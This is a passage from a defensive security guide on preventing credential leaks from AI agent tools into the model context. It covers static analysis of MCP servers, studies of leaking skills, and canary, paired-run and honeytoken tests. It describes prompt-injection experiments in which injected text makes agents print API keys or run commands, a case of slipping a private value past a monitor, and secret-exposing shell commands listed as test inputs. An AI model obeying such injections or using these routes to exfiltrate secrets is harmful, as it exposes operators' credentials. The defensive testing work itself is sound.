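| 4 | A marked return value marks the variable that receives it | `address` |
| 8 | A marked part marks the whole structure | `details` |
| 9 | A marked value at a sink produces a report | The path from DB_PASSWORD to the return |

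The report lists each step, so the developer can see that deleting the address from line 8 closes the path.

Line 10 is harder to judge. The function run_query receives the marked address and returns rows of orders. If the analyser assumes that a result contains whatever went into the call, it will also report line 10, which is a false alarm. If it assumes that library functions return clean data, it will miss a library that does include the address in its results. Someone has to specify for the analyser whether run_query's results can contain the address.

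The analyser needs a separate rule for exceptions. If the developer removed the error handling, a failed connection would raise the library's own error, which might contain the address, and the analyser would find no faulty return statement in the handler. To catch this leak, it has to mark errors raised by functions that received marked data and treat any exception that leaves the handler as a sink.

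### When the sink is a return statement

General-purpose analysers look for marked data that reaches a dangerous operation, such as a shell command, a database query or a network request. Line 9 is an ordinary return, but the MCP framework sends its value to the harness, which adds it to the model context. Most returns in a program are harmless, so the analyser has to know which functions are handlers.

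Handlers can be hard to recognise. Of the 100 Python servers that Hou and colleagues examined, 54 declared tools with a marker above the function, as in line 1. Another 13 used a single function that receives every call and passes it on by tool name, and 32 used some other or mixed arrangement. Among 100 JavaScript and TypeScript servers, the single function was the most common style, used by 44. An analyser that looks only for the marker would miss the handlers in nearly half of the Python servers.

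To see how much this matters, Hou and colleagues ran five analysers on 32 publicly confirmed vulnerabilities in MCP servers.

| Analyser | Vulnerabilities found, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| CodeQL, default queries | 1 |
| Semgrep | 8 |
| Snyk Code | 10 |
| MCPScan | 11 |
| MCP-BiFlow | 30 |

MCP-BiFlow's own developers tested it, and the test set contains only vulnerable code, so it can't show how often any of the tools raises a false alarm. Most of the flaws in the set let input from the model reach a dangerous operation on the server, which is the opposite direction from a password leaving in a tool result. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) likewise describes queries that treat a handler's parameters as the sources. A server could pass every such query and still return its password on line 9, so a reviewer who receives a clean scan should ask which sources and sinks it used.

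CodeQL's low score reflects its default queries. Users can write their own, and both large studies of leaking credentials described below used custom queries.

### A study of 10,655 MCP servers

In June 2026, Yan and colleagues reported running six CodeQL rules on 10,655 MCP servers in Python, Go, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. The rules flagged 1,317 servers, or 12.4 per cent. A server can match several rules.

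| Rule | What it matches | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A secret in the source code itself | 293 |
| L2 | Code that prints or logs personal data, such as an email address | 628 |
| L3 | Code that prints or logs a credential, such as a token | 1,110 |
| L4 | Code that reads a sensitive file, such as .env | 18 |
| L5 | Data from a sensitive file that reaches a web request, a tool result or another outside output | 10 |
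| L6 | A sensitive variable that reaches one of the same outputs | 43 |

Only L5 and L6 cover tool results, the most direct route to the model. Together they account for at most 53 servers, about 0.5 per cent of the total, and some of these may not have leaked anything to a model. In one of the study's examples, a server reads BRAVE_API_KEY and puts it in a header of its web requests. Yan and colleagues count this as a leak because the key leaves the machine. But the service has to receive the key to check it, and the key stays out of the model context unless the service sends it back.

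The 12.4 per cent figure therefore mostly measures careless printing and logging, so it is not an estimate of how many servers show their secrets to a model. Logging a secret is still a weakness, but the secret reaches the model only through a further step, such as a shell tool reading the log.

Yan and colleagues checked 200 randomly chosen flagged servers by hand and confirmed 192, which gives a precision (the share of flags that are correct) of 96 per cent under their broad definition of a leak. The study does not measure how many leaks the rules missed. Yan and colleagues report that they saw no such false negatives, but a sample of flagged servers cannot contain any, and they describe no check of the 9,338 servers that the rules did not flag.

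The analyser probably misses some leaks. Its rules identify many secrets by looking for words such as "token" and "password" in their names. If the shop kept its whole connection address in a variable named dsn, the name would not match. To reduce false alarms, the analyser also discards expressions that wrap a value in functions such as len, hex, str and repr. This makes sense for len, which returns only a length. But in Python, str(password) is the password, so the filter could discard a real leak.

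### Credentials printed by ClawHub skills

Printing a secret is more serious in an agent skill than in an MCP server, because a skill's printed output goes straight into the model's context. In March 2026, ClawHub, the largest public registry of skills, held 48,682 skills, and Li and colleagues searched all of them for this flaw.

Their query counts every read of an environment variable as a source, along with reads of credential files such as those in ~/.ssh. It flagged 2,511 skills in which data from a source could reach a print or logging call without passing through a redaction function.

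The researchers then sorted the flags by whether the few lines around each print statement showed signs of a credential, such as a variable named after a key. They found such signs in 433 skills and reviewed all of them by hand. Only 22, or 5.1 per cent, printed a real secret. A second reviewer independently labelled 150 of the cases and agreed on every one.

Most of the flags were wrong because environment variables hold many things besides secrets. The query could not distinguish a password from a host name, a file path or a public identifier. For example, a skill that prints "Connecting to db.internal" would trigger the query if the host name came from an environment variable. The query also flagged skills that printed only a credential's name, or a preview with most characters hidden.

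Another 2,075 flagged skills had no sign of a credential near the print. Li and colleagues reviewed a random sample of 100 and found 6 real leaks, which suggests about 125 in the whole group. Because the sample was small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 260. Signs of a credential near the print hardly helped identify real leaks, since about 5 per cent of the flags with them were real, compared with about 6 per cent of those without.

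In 5 of the 6 leaks, the skill read the secret in a different function or file from the one that printed it. For example, a skill might load a token in `config.py`, store it in a variable named `value`, and print that variable in `main.py`. Searching more text around the print statement would not reveal that `value` holds a token. Widening the search to the whole function added as many as 597 skills to the 433, but only one of the 34 added skills that the researchers sampled was a real leak.

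Searching for signs of a credential where the skill read the data worked better than searching near the print. Using a somewhat stricter version of the query, Li and colleagues picked out 652 of the skills that had shown no such signs near the print. About 11 per cent of a sample of 100 were real leaks. A reviewer with limited time should start with the source of each reported path.

The researchers also had a language model judge the 433 cases. Between 81 and 89 per cent of the cases it accepted were real leaks, compared with 5.1 per cent of all 433, but it rejected 5 or 6 of the 22 real leaks. Missing that many might be acceptable when ranking a long list, but not when deciding which flags a reviewer may ignore.

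### What a flag and a clean result mean

A flag means the analyser found a possible path from something it counts as a source to something it counts as a sink. How likely a flag is to be a real leak depends on those definitions and on what the reviewers accept as a leak. Yan and colleagues confirmed 96 per cent of the flags they checked, and Li and colleagues confirmed 5.1 per cent. These rates do not show that one analyser is better, because Li and colleagues required a genuine secret value to reach the output, while Yan and colleagues also counted personal data and keys sent to outside services.

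Low precision can be workable for a single system. If an analyser reports 40 paths in the shop's tools and only two are real, an engineer can read all 40 in a day or two. Across a registry of thousands of skills, at the same precision, the raw number of flags is almost useless as a count of leaks. The query flagged 5.2 per cent of ClawHub's skills, but the 22 confirmed leaks plus the estimated 125 come to about 150, or 0.3 per cent.

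A clean result means the analyser found no leaking path in the code it could follow. It does not cover sources that nobody listed, or files in a language the analyser cannot read. The code scans of ClawHub covered Python and JavaScript, but 14 per cent of the skills also include shell scripts, and CodeQL could not process some of the JavaScript. A skill whose shell script runs `echo $API_TOKEN` could therefore have received a clean result.

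Li and colleagues also did not estimate how many leaks were in skills that the printing query did not flag, so their figure of 125 covers only flagged skills. In a related search for code that attackers could exploit, they acknowledge that they cannot put a limit on the number of flows CodeQL misses. Chen and others ran the skills of another registry and confirmed 352 leaks in 17,022 skills. This rate is much higher, though the two registries may simply differ.

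Before trusting a clean result, a reviewer can run the same query on the ten-line handler, which has a known leak. If the query misses that leak, a clean result for the rest of the server is weak evidence that no other leaks exist.

### Calls missing from the graph

To follow data from one function to another, an analyser needs a call graph, in which each node is a function and each edge means that one function can call another. If an edge is missing, the mark stops there. Suppose the shop supports several databases and changes line 4 to choose the helper function from a dictionary:

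```
address = address_makers[kind]("shop", password)
```

If the analyser cannot determine which function the dictionary will supply, it may leave `address` unmarked. It then reports no leak, although line 9 returns the password.

*Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph Analysis* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) describes a similar failure in a short Java program. The program uses reflection to load a class by name, and the name is in a variable. The analyser OPAL handles such calls only when the name appears as fixed text, so it leaves out the call that follows and doesn't warn the user. Missing edges can also cause false alarms, for instance when the missing call leads to a redactor.

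Several kinds of code common in tool servers can hide a call or take the data out of the analyser's reach:

| Code | Example | Why the analyser can lose the path |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | `getattr(self, "handle_" + name)` | The program builds the function's name as it runs |
| Functions stored as values | `handlers[name](args)` | The call depends on what the dictionary holds |
| Callbacks | A framework runs a function after login | The developer's code never calls the function |
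| Implicit calls | `with connection:` | Python itself runs the set-up and clean-up functions |
| Native code | A Python database driver in C | The analyser reads only the Python code |
| Subprocesses | `subprocess.run(["psql", address])` | The data passes to a separate program |
| Several languages | A TypeScript server that starts a Python script | Neither language's call graph contains the other's functions |

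JavaScript has a problem similar to the dictionary problem. *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (2022) traces a call missing from the call graph to code that looks up a function by a computed property name.

Researchers measure these gaps by running programs and checking what share of the observed functions or calls the graph contains, which is called its recall. Samhi, Just and colleagues (2024), in *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis*, ran 1,000 Android apps for five minutes each and compared the results with the graphs from 13 analysers. On average, the graphs missed 61 per cent of the functions that ran, a recall of 39 per cent. Even in the best case, they missed at least 40 per cent. Analysers that listed fewer impossible calls tended to miss more real ones, so a tool may raise few false alarms partly because it overlooks code.

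Android apps depend heavily on callbacks, so the figure may not apply to tool servers. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) collects measurements for other languages. In a study of 31 Java programs, the median recall was 88 per cent. In a study of 39 Python projects, the call-graph builder PyCG found 49 per cent of the calls that researchers observed. Many of the missed calls were to Python's built-in types, which may matter less in a search for leaks than missed calls to the developer's own code.

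Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski also tested whether code that an analyser marks as unreachable can still run. They used Joern, which builds a graph of a program's code, on asciinema, a program that records terminal sessions. Joern's graph contained no route from the program's starting points to 123 of its 134 functions, but 113 of those 123 ran when the researchers executed the program. In Sublist3r, a program that queries search engines, 19 of 24 supposedly unreachable functions ran. The researchers chose these two programs because Joern's graphs differed from graphs that people had made by hand, so the error rates are probably higher than in typical Python code.

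Restoring just four missing edges made 50 of asciinema's 113 functions reachable. Three of the four belonged to the code that stores a class for each command and later runs the one the user chose. A server that looks up its tools by name has a similar structure, so one missing edge of this kind could hide everything a tool does from the analysis. In a small separate test, Joern also failed to follow a function call through a dictionary.

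One remedy is to have the analyser report "unknown" when its graph looks incomplete. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tried a rule that checks for warning signs around each function, such as having no known callers. It changed the verdict for 62 of the 113 asciinema functions, but for none of the five where the verdict had dismissed a possible security flaw, even though all five functions ran. The missing edge was often several calls away, outside the area the rule checked.

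Rafieian and colleagues instead add warnings inside the analyser, at the points where it cannot resolve a call. Their system, CGRizz, compares the call graph with calls observed in test programs, and a language model suggests a possible cause for each missing call. CGRizz accepts the cause only if three separate checks support it. The warnings flagged between 74 and 92 per cent of the gaps in unseen programs. CGRizz covers three analysers for Java, so it would not help with the shop's Python server yet, but a list of unresolved calls would help a reviewer decide which code to read by hand.

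Another choice is to assume the worst about anything the analyser cannot follow. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe an analyser they built for tool servers in Rust, which lists what each tool might do, such as writing files or using the network. They note that it cannot analyse shell commands, databases or web services, and that reliable analysis is much harder in Python and JavaScript. In a test with three scenarios, decisions based on static analysis alone blocked every unwanted action, but they also blocked a file change that the user had requested, because the analyser could not determine in advance which file the tool would write.

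Static analysis is therefore most useful for narrow tools. The shop's query_orders has one secret and two return statements, and an engineer can check by hand the few calls an analyser cannot resolve. The shell tool has almost nothing to analyse, because its code only runs whatever command the model writes. For that tool, the engineer has to find out which secrets a command could read.

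## Testing with canaries

A canary, or marker, is a unique fake secret that a tester puts in place of a real one before running a tool. If the canary turns up in the model context, data can flow from that source to the model, even if the diagram or code analysis showed no such path. The tester doesn't need to read the tool's code, so canaries also work on a shell, a compiled database driver or another company's MCP server.

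### The procedure

A test of the shop's agent has five steps:

1. Make a copy of the system without any real secrets, and plant a different marker at each source in the inventory, including DB_PASSWORD, the courier's token, the .env file, the SSH key and the address of the Git repository.
2. Set up stand-ins for the database and the outside services, and have them accept the markers as valid credentials.
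3. Run each tool, both with calls that work and with every failure the tester can cause.
4. Record the complete body of every request that the harness sends to the model.
5. Search the recorded requests for each marker.

Each source must have a different marker so that a match identifies where the leak came from. If DB_PASSWORD and the .env file held the same fake password, the tester would not know which to fix. Sources missing from the inventory get no marker, so the test cannot detect leaks from them.

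The tests use stand-in services because a real service would reject a fake credential. Every call to query_orders would then end in "login refused", and the code that returns rows would never run. For tokens issued at run time, a stand-in login server can issue a marker as the token.

The tester can also replace the model with a small program that saves each request from the harness and answers with a prepared reply asking for the next tool call. For harnesses that use Claude models, the tester can direct requests to this program by setting `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, the variable Harness uses to send requests to its broker. With prepared replies, the tester can ensure that every tool runs, including tools a real model would rarely choose. For the shell, the replies should include the commands most likely to expose a secret, such as `printenv`, `ps aux`, `git remote -v` and `cat /proc/self/environ`.

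Errors are a common way for secrets to escape, so the tester should cause them on purpose:

| Condition | How to cause it |
|---|---|
| Database unreachable | Stop the test database |
| Login refused | Make the database reject the marker |
| Badly formed address | Use a marker that contains an @ sign |
| Timeout | Add a long delay to the stand-in service |
| Output too long | Return more rows than the harness keeps |
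| Service returns the credential | Have the stand-in courier quote the token in a 401 error |
| Log read by another tool | Cause a database error, then print the debug log in the shell |
| Long session | Continue until the harness summarises the conversation |

### Why the request is the best place to search

Data from every channel the model can see ends up in the request to the model provider, so a leak by any route appears there once a test exercises that route. The main exception is material the provider adds on its own servers, which the tester should look for in the provider's responses.

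Searching the model's replies is a weaker test, because a model can read a password without repeating it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that even when a model correctly refuses to reveal a secret, its harmless-looking answers carry some information about the secret's value. A model trained to exploit this leak extracted full US Social Security numbers from agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Searching those answers for the number could have found nothing until the attack was complete.

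Some researchers search the replies because they are testing whether a model protects a secret it can access. In *Whispers in the Machine*, Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues (2024) gave agents access to a secret, told them to protect it, and counted a leak when the exact string appeared in a message the attacker could see. They call this measure a conservative lower bound, since a system that cannot protect a fixed string is unlikely to protect information a model can paraphrase. In the shop, the model should never receive the password, so a marker in the request is already a failure.

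The tester has to unpack the request before searching it. The harness may compress the body, and the JSON format common in model requests writes a line break inside a string as the two characters `\n`. An SSH key has many lines, so a search for the whole key could fail, whereas a search for each line would succeed. The tester also has to run text recognition on screenshots before searching them.

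### Designing the markers

A marker should have the same format as the credential it replaces. Some programs check a key's prefix or length before using it and would reject a marker in the wrong format before reaching the code that leaks. Some filters identify secrets by the value's format and others by the variable's name, so the test should also use the real variable names.

The redactor must receive the canary markers the same way it receives real secrets. Suppose the harness gives the redactor the secrets in its settings file at startup. If the tester adds the marker for a login token by hand, the redactor will remove it and the test will pass. But a real token issued an hour into the session would still reach the model, because the redactor never received it.

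A long canary prevents accidental matches. Evertz and colleagues used a four-digit password in one experiment, which was enough to check whether an agent had emailed it to an attacker. But in the shop's requests, four digits could easily match an order number. Sixteen characters, most of them random, are enough for almost any test.

Programs may also encode a secret before printing it. For the marker wren-7K2Xv9Tm4Qd, the tester could search for these strings:

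| Form | String |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | wren-7K2Xv9Tm4Qd |
| Base64, with 0, 3, 6 … characters before it | d3Jlbi03SzJYdjlUbTRR |
| Base64, with 1, 4, 7 … characters before it | ZW4tN0syWHY5VG00 |
| Base64, with 2, 5, 8 … characters before it | cmVuLTdLMlh2OVRtNFFk |
| Hexadecimal | 7772656e2d374b32587639546d345164 |
| Reversed | dQ4mT9vX2K7-nerw |

The three base64 entries cover the three possible alignments, as in a redactor's search list. The tester can also decode anything in the request that looks like base64 or hexadecimal and search the result, which catches secrets that were encoded twice.

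A harness that keeps only the last 2,000 characters of a long output might cut a marker in half, so the tester should search for every eight-character piece of the marker. A 16-character marker has nine such pieces. Eight random letters and digits have about 218 trillion possible values, so chance matches are very unlikely. Four-character pieces would be too short, because each would match about seven times in 100 million random characters.

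### Checking that the test can fail

A search that finds no markers may mean that none leaked, or that the test is broken. For example, the recorder might have saved only part of each request, or the harness might have loaded a .env file other than the planted one.

A positive control distinguishes these cases. The tester switches the redactor off, stops the database and calls query_orders again. The library's error should now carry the marker into the request, and the test should fail. If the test still passes, the tester has to repair it before trusting its results.

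That control checks only one channel and one form of the secret. A dummy tool can check more by returning the marker in each encoded form, then placing it in a tool description and an error. If the design has no redactor on the path because the password is in another process, the tester can temporarily set DB_PASSWORD in the shell's environment and run `printenv`. Running the search once with no markers planted is also useful, because any match is then a false alarm.

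Recording what enters the redactor, R, makes a clean result easier to interpret. If the marker reaches R but not the request, only R protects the password on that path, and the developer may want to fix the tool as well. If the marker never reaches R, the test has not exercised R.

Wang and Zhang (2026) used staged markers of this kind to study prompt injection in *Kill-Chain Canaries*. They put a unique token in the injected instructions and recorded whether it reached a tool result, the agent's memory, a second agent and finally an outgoing message. In one scenario, two Claude models received the token in all 40 runs but never wrote it to memory. A test that checked only outgoing messages could not have distinguished these runs from runs in which the token never reached a model. A credential would already have leaked when the tool result brought it into the model's context.

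### What 300 clean runs can show

Suppose each run of the agent leaks with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs are all clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 per cent and n at 300, this is about 4.9 per cent. So if the true leak rate were 1 per cent or more, 300 clean runs in a row would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. This makes 1 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound on the leak rate. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives a quick estimate of this bound. Smaller tests give looser bounds. For their 40 runs without a token in memory, Wang and Zhang report a 95 per cent interval of 0 to 8 per cent.

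A bound of 1 per cent still allows serious leaks. A leak that occurs once in 1,000 runs has a 74 per cent chance of not appearing in 300 runs, because 0.999³⁰⁰ is about 0.74. The tester would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, and a busy agent might do that many in a day.

The bound also applies only to runs like those in the test. If the database was up during all 300 runs, they provide no evidence about runs during an outage. Repeating one question with the same prepared replies adds almost no evidence, since each run takes the same path.

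Forcing the error path is more useful than repeating ordinary runs. Suppose query_orders leaks whenever the database is down, which happens in one run in 1,000. Three hundred ordinary runs have a 26 per cent chance of finding the leak, while a single run with the database stopped will find it. Repeated runs with a real model can still reveal sequences of tool calls that nobody thought to script.

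Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, measured how much a limited search misses. They planted secrets in language models and recorded the responses to all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set. In 30 cases, at least one prompt extracted the secret. A random choice of 256 prompts would be expected to find no leak in 41 per cent of those cases. If only one of the 4,096 prompts leaks, 256 random tests will miss it 94 per cent of the time. These secrets were in the models themselves, but limited testing can also miss leaks in a harness that leaks only for certain inputs.

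Feng and Stiller also found that running prompts in batches instead of one at a time changed the verdict in one of 48 cases. A test should therefore run the agent the same way the live system does.

### Paired runs

A marker search finds only the forms of a secret that the tester thought to look for. To catch other forms, the tester can do a paired run, which means running the agent twice, changing only the secret, and comparing everything the model would see. Any difference must come from the secret, so this directly tests noninterference for that pair of runs.

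The shop could do this as follows:

1. Run a session with a real model and save the model's replies.
2. Reset the database, the files and the clock, set the database password to one value, and replay the saved replies.
3. Repeat step 2 with a different password.
4. Compare the two sets of recorded requests byte by byte.

Replaying the replies removes the model's randomness. When the requests match in both runs, the replayed replies are the same ones the model would have given with its random choices fixed, because the same first request would produce the same first reply, which leads to the second request, and so on. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, also compares two runs with the model's random choices held the same.

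The requests may differ in harmless ways, such as in timestamps, process numbers and the names of temporary files. To find these differences, the tester first runs the session twice with the same password, then holds each varying value constant or leaves it out of the comparison. The comparison can't detect a leak through a value that was left out.

Suppose the shop's database library names each pool of connections after a hash of the connection address, a short code computed from the address text, which includes the password. An error might read "pool 5d1c09ae exhausted" in one run and "pool 83f2b7c4 exhausted" in the other. Searching for the marker would not find the password there, but comparing the paired runs would reveal the difference. An attacker who knew the rest of the address could find a common password by hashing the address with likely passwords until one matched.

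Paired runs also catch a message that gives the password's length, a tool that prints the password's last four characters, and a warning that appears only when the password has no digits, but only if the two passwords differ in the relevant way. If both have sixteen characters, the comparison will not reveal that the agent leaks their length. The tester should try several pairs, including passwords of different lengths and one with an unusual character. The database has to accept every password used.

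The comparison should cover the number, order and, where it matters, timing of the requests as well as their text. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply, and a monitor then lets the agent send one message with exactly that text. Just before the reply is sent, an injected instruction makes the agent try to send a private value. If the value differs from the reply, the monitor blocks it and the reply goes out as planned. If the two are the same, the monitor lets the injected message through and blocks the planned one. An outsider receives the same single message in both cases, but it arrives one step earlier when the private value matches the reply, which a comparison of message contents alone would miss.

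A marker search is still the better first test because it is simpler to set up, works despite random variation and immediately identifies the source of a leak.

### Canaries in 17,022 skills

Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran a large canary test in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026). They randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on the SkillsMP marketplace. Running every skill would have taken too long, so they first searched the code and instructions for signs that a skill handled credentials carelessly. This left 3,156 candidates.

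The researchers ran each candidate skill with Claude Code in its own container. The fake credentials resembled real ones, such as Amazon and OpenAI keys, and each contained a marker unique to the skill. The researchers planted them in environment variables, configuration files and, where a skill's documentation called for it, its arguments. They then monitored network traffic, printed output and files written to unexpected places.

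The researchers ran each skill three times under each of two conditions. In the ordinary condition, the agent received a request based on the skill's advertised purpose. In the adversarial condition, the material the skill processed also contained an injected instruction, such as text on a web page telling the agent to output the API key. The researchers flagged a skill if it showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or at least one adversarial run.

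This flagged 1,427 skills, which three of the researchers reviewed by hand. They judged 907 harmless, usually because the skill had sent a credential to a service that needed it. The other 520 leaked credentials, 437 through carelessness and 83 by malicious design. Printed output was the most common route, used by 394 of the 520.

Of the 520 skills, 237 leaked in at least one adversarial round but in no more than one ordinary round. Chen and colleagues call these leaks attack-induced, but three rounds are too few to be sure. A skill that leaked at random in 30 per cent of runs, with or without an attack, would show this pattern about half the time.

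Requiring two ordinary rounds also makes rare leaks harder to find. A unique marker in the printed output proves a flow, so one appearance should be enough. The requirement makes sense for discarding doubtful signs, such as an unexpected network connection.

### Why two studies found different leak rates

Li and colleagues searched the code of every skill on ClawHub and found far fewer leaks. They excluded malicious skills, so the closest comparison is with the 352 carelessly written skills that Chen and colleagues found exposing credentials through logs, debugging output or service responses.

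| | Chen and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | SkillsMP, February 2026 | ClawHub, March 2026 |
| Skills studied | 17,022 | 48,682 |
| How they confirmed leaks | Ran candidates with fake credentials, then reviewed them by hand | Reviewed flagged code by hand |
| Leaking skills | 352 | 22 confirmed, about 125 more estimated |
| Share of skills | 2.1% | 0.3% |

The rate on SkillsMP is about seven times as high. Even if the registries themselves differ, the methods probably explain part of the gap.

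Chen and colleagues tested a skill and an agent together, so if an injected instruction made the agent print its own environment variables, the marker would appear in the output even if the skill's code printed nothing. In live tests by Li and colleagues, an agent ran an injected command with 97 of 200 flagged skills, and in 95 of those cases its shell ran the command before the skill had started. When they repeated the 97 cases, the injection succeeded in 92 with the shell and in 10 with a tool that passed arguments on as plain text. Those tests used GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model than current agents use, but they show that a leak during a skill's run need not come from the skill.

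With the 237 attack-induced cases excluded, 200 of the careless skills leaked by any route in at least two ordinary rounds. That is 1.2 per cent of the sample, still about four times the ClawHub rate.

Running the skills can also reveal secrets that exist only at run time, such as a token that a service issues after login. But Chen and colleagues never ran the 13,866 skills that their initial search excluded. That search did not follow a secret from one variable to another, so both studies probably missed leaks.

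The definition of a leak may matter more than the registry. Snyk, which sells security software, scanned ClawHub when it had 3,984 skills and reported that 283 of them (7.1 per cent) exposed credentials. It counted skills whose instructions tell the agent to pass keys through the model's context, whereas Li and colleagues' figure covers only code that prints a real secret. Snyk's broader definition is more relevant to the property in the shop's design, because a key in the context is a leak however it got there. Comparing the methods fairly would require running both on the same skills with the same definition.

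### Harness's release tests

Canary tests are most useful when rerun after every change. Harness reports that it tests each new version of its agent container before publishing it, and that a single failure blocks publication. One test checks that the agent's environment holds only placeholders. Another checks that the broker refuses to add a credential to a request for the wrong host, and a third tries to bypass the network proxy.

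The company also replayed a real breach with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. By its account, the original attack obtained 709 environment variables, including working database passwords and service tokens. The same step in the Harness container returned 33 variables and no usable credential. Attempts to read the broker's files failed, as did attempts to contact an outside server in eight ways.

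These are the company's own claims, and it does not name the breach. The fall from 709 variables to 33 is weak evidence, because a new container may have few variables anyway. The absence of a usable credential matters much more. An outside tester could check for one by planting a marker in every variable, including some whose names do not suggest a secret, such as ORDERS_DSN.

Harness lists no separate test of whether its broker removes credentials from a service's response. A stand-in service that returns the token in a 401 error would test this. The replay showed that the agent could not reach the cloud provider's metadata server, but the published results do not cover the broker's replacement for that server.

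### Canaries in live systems

An operator can also leave canaries in the running system, where security engineers often call them honeytokens. The shop could place an unused password beside the real settings and have the harness search for it in each model request before sending the request. A match would reveal an open path that the tests had missed, and the harness could stop the request. The database could also raise an alarm if anyone tried to log in with the unused password.

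Honeytokens must look real because an attacker may try to avoid them. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, note that a wrong prefix, checksum, length or degree of randomness can give a fake away. They consider a context that holds m real credentials and k honeytokens, from which an attacker steals one at random. If the detector misses a stolen honeytoken with probability β, the chance of catching the theft is

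k/(m + k) × (1 − β)

With one real credential, four honeytokens and a 10 per cent miss rate, the chance of detecting an attacker who steals one credential at random is 72 per cent. This chance falls towards zero if the attacker can tell which credential is real, for example because a tool's description mentions it. Encoding the stolen value raises the miss rate. Chauhan and Revankar describe their results as preliminary.

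A honeytoken in the shell's environment will also trigger an alert when a developer asks the agent to run `printenv` for an innocent reason. The team should still investigate, because a real secret stored in the same place would have reached the model too.

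## Finding the edges the diagram left out

The search for forbidden paths covers only the flows in the diagram, so it can be done correctly and still lead to a false conclusion if the diagram omits an edge. A canary can reveal an omitted edge because it tests the flows in the running system.

### What a missing arrow means

The search treats every edge missing from the diagram as impossible. Logicians call this the closed-world assumption, under which anything a record does not list is false. If a train timetable shows no train at 9:40, people can safely assume that none runs, because the railway runs its trains from the timetable. But engineers often draw a diagram once and then change the system. *Checking security compliance between models and code* (Tuma, Peldszus and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which only 26 per cent of the open-source projects examined had ever updated their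 design diagrams.

In *Compositional Certification for MILS* (2007), John Rushby points out that missing arrows matter especially in security design diagrams, where they implicitly mean that two components do not interact. (MILS is an approach to building high-security systems, developed largely for the US military.) Rushby adds that people often read diagrams this way without realising it. The search treats a missing arrow the same way whether an engineer left it out because something blocks the flow or because nobody thought of it.

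Adding an edge to the diagram can create a forbidden path but can't remove one, because every existing path remains. So if the search finds a forbidden path made of real flows, that result holds whatever edges are added later, but a single new edge can overturn a finding that no forbidden path exists.

### The 23 undrawn edges in the shop's diagram

The shop's diagram has six nodes: the launch environment E, the database tool D, the shell B, the debug log L, the redactor R and the model context C. Six nodes allow 6 × 5 = 30 directed edges. The designer drew 7 and, by leaving out the other 23, implicitly claimed that those flows don't exist.

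Property 1 requires every path from E to C to pass through R, and Property 2 requires the same of every path from E to B. Both hold in the diagram, because a search from E with R deleted reaches D and L but not B or C. Adding any of the six possible edges from E, D or L to B or C would create a path that avoids R, violating at least one of the properties.

| Undrawn edge | How the flow could exist | What it breaks |
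|---|---|---|
| E→B | The shell inherits DB_PASSWORD | Property 2 |
| L→B | A shell command reads the debug log | Property 2 |
| D→B | The database tool leaves its connection address in a temporary file that the shell can open | Property 2 |
| D→C | An exception skips the redactor | Both |
| E→C | The harness copies a setting containing the password into the system prompt | Both |
| L→C | The harness adds the last few log lines to an error message after redaction | Both |

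The three edges into C break both properties because the model can pass what it reads to the shell along C→B. The most likely omissions are E→B, L→B and D→C, since each follows from the ordinary behaviour of a shell, a log or an exception.

Seven of the other 17 undrawn edges touch R, so the search deletes them when it deletes R. Another nine lead to E, D or L, which the search reaches anyway. The last is B→C, which matters only in combination with another edge.

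B→C would exist if some shell output skipped the redactor, for example because the harness reports a timed-out command's partial output as an error. This edge alone breaks neither property, because in the diagram the password never reaches the shell. Adding only E→B breaks Property 2, but Property 1 still holds because everything the shell prints still goes through R. With both edges, the password can go from E to B to C, and Property 1 fails too.

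Two developers could cause this without either making an obvious mistake. One lets the shell inherit the environment so that tests can find their settings, and the other makes timeouts easier to debug. If each developer checks Property 1 on a diagram that includes only their own change, both checks pass, so someone also has to check the combined system.

Small doubts about single edges also add up. Any one of the six critical flows would break Property 2. If a designer were 95 per cent sure that each flow was absent, and the flows were independent, the chance of being wrong about the property would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent.

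If the search reaches r nodes and misses u others, not counting redactors, there are r × u undrawn edges from the reached nodes to the missed ones. These are the edges to examine first. For example, if a diagram has 20 nodes and two are redactors, a search that reaches eight of the other 18 misses ten, which leaves 80 edges to examine first out of 380 possible edges.

The count does not include nodes that nobody drew. For example, Codex's snapshot of the shell environment could add a file that receives data from E and passes it to B. To allow for this, a reviewer can ask whether data could get from E to B by any route missing from the diagram, direct or indirect.

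### How the redactor hides a missing edge

Suppose the shell inherits the environment, so the edge E→B exists, and a tester has planted the marker wren-7K2Xv9Tm4Qd in DB_PASSWORD. The tester has the shell run `printenv` and then searches the request to the model for the marker. The marker passes from E through B to R, which replaces it with fixed text, so the search finds nothing and the test passes.

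This result is correct for Property 1 in that run, but Property 2 is still false because the shell holds the password and a command could send it to another computer. Repeating the test a thousand times would not reveal this problem.

Testing Property 2 requires searching its own sink, the shell. The tester can look for the marker in the shell's environment, in its arguments and in the files its commands open. Searching the text that enters R also helps, but it would miss a command that sent the password elsewhere without printing it.

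### Reviews and tests with the same gap

If the shop's tester writes one test for each drawn edge, all seven can pass and the report can show 100 per cent coverage, even though no test covers E→B, which is missing from the diagram.

When security reviewers go through a diagram arrow by arrow, adding more reviewers helps only with the edges that were drawn. If two reviewers work independently and each has a 90 per cent chance of spotting a fault in a drawn edge, both will miss it 1 per cent of the time, but they will both miss an undrawn edge every time if neither looks beyond the diagram.

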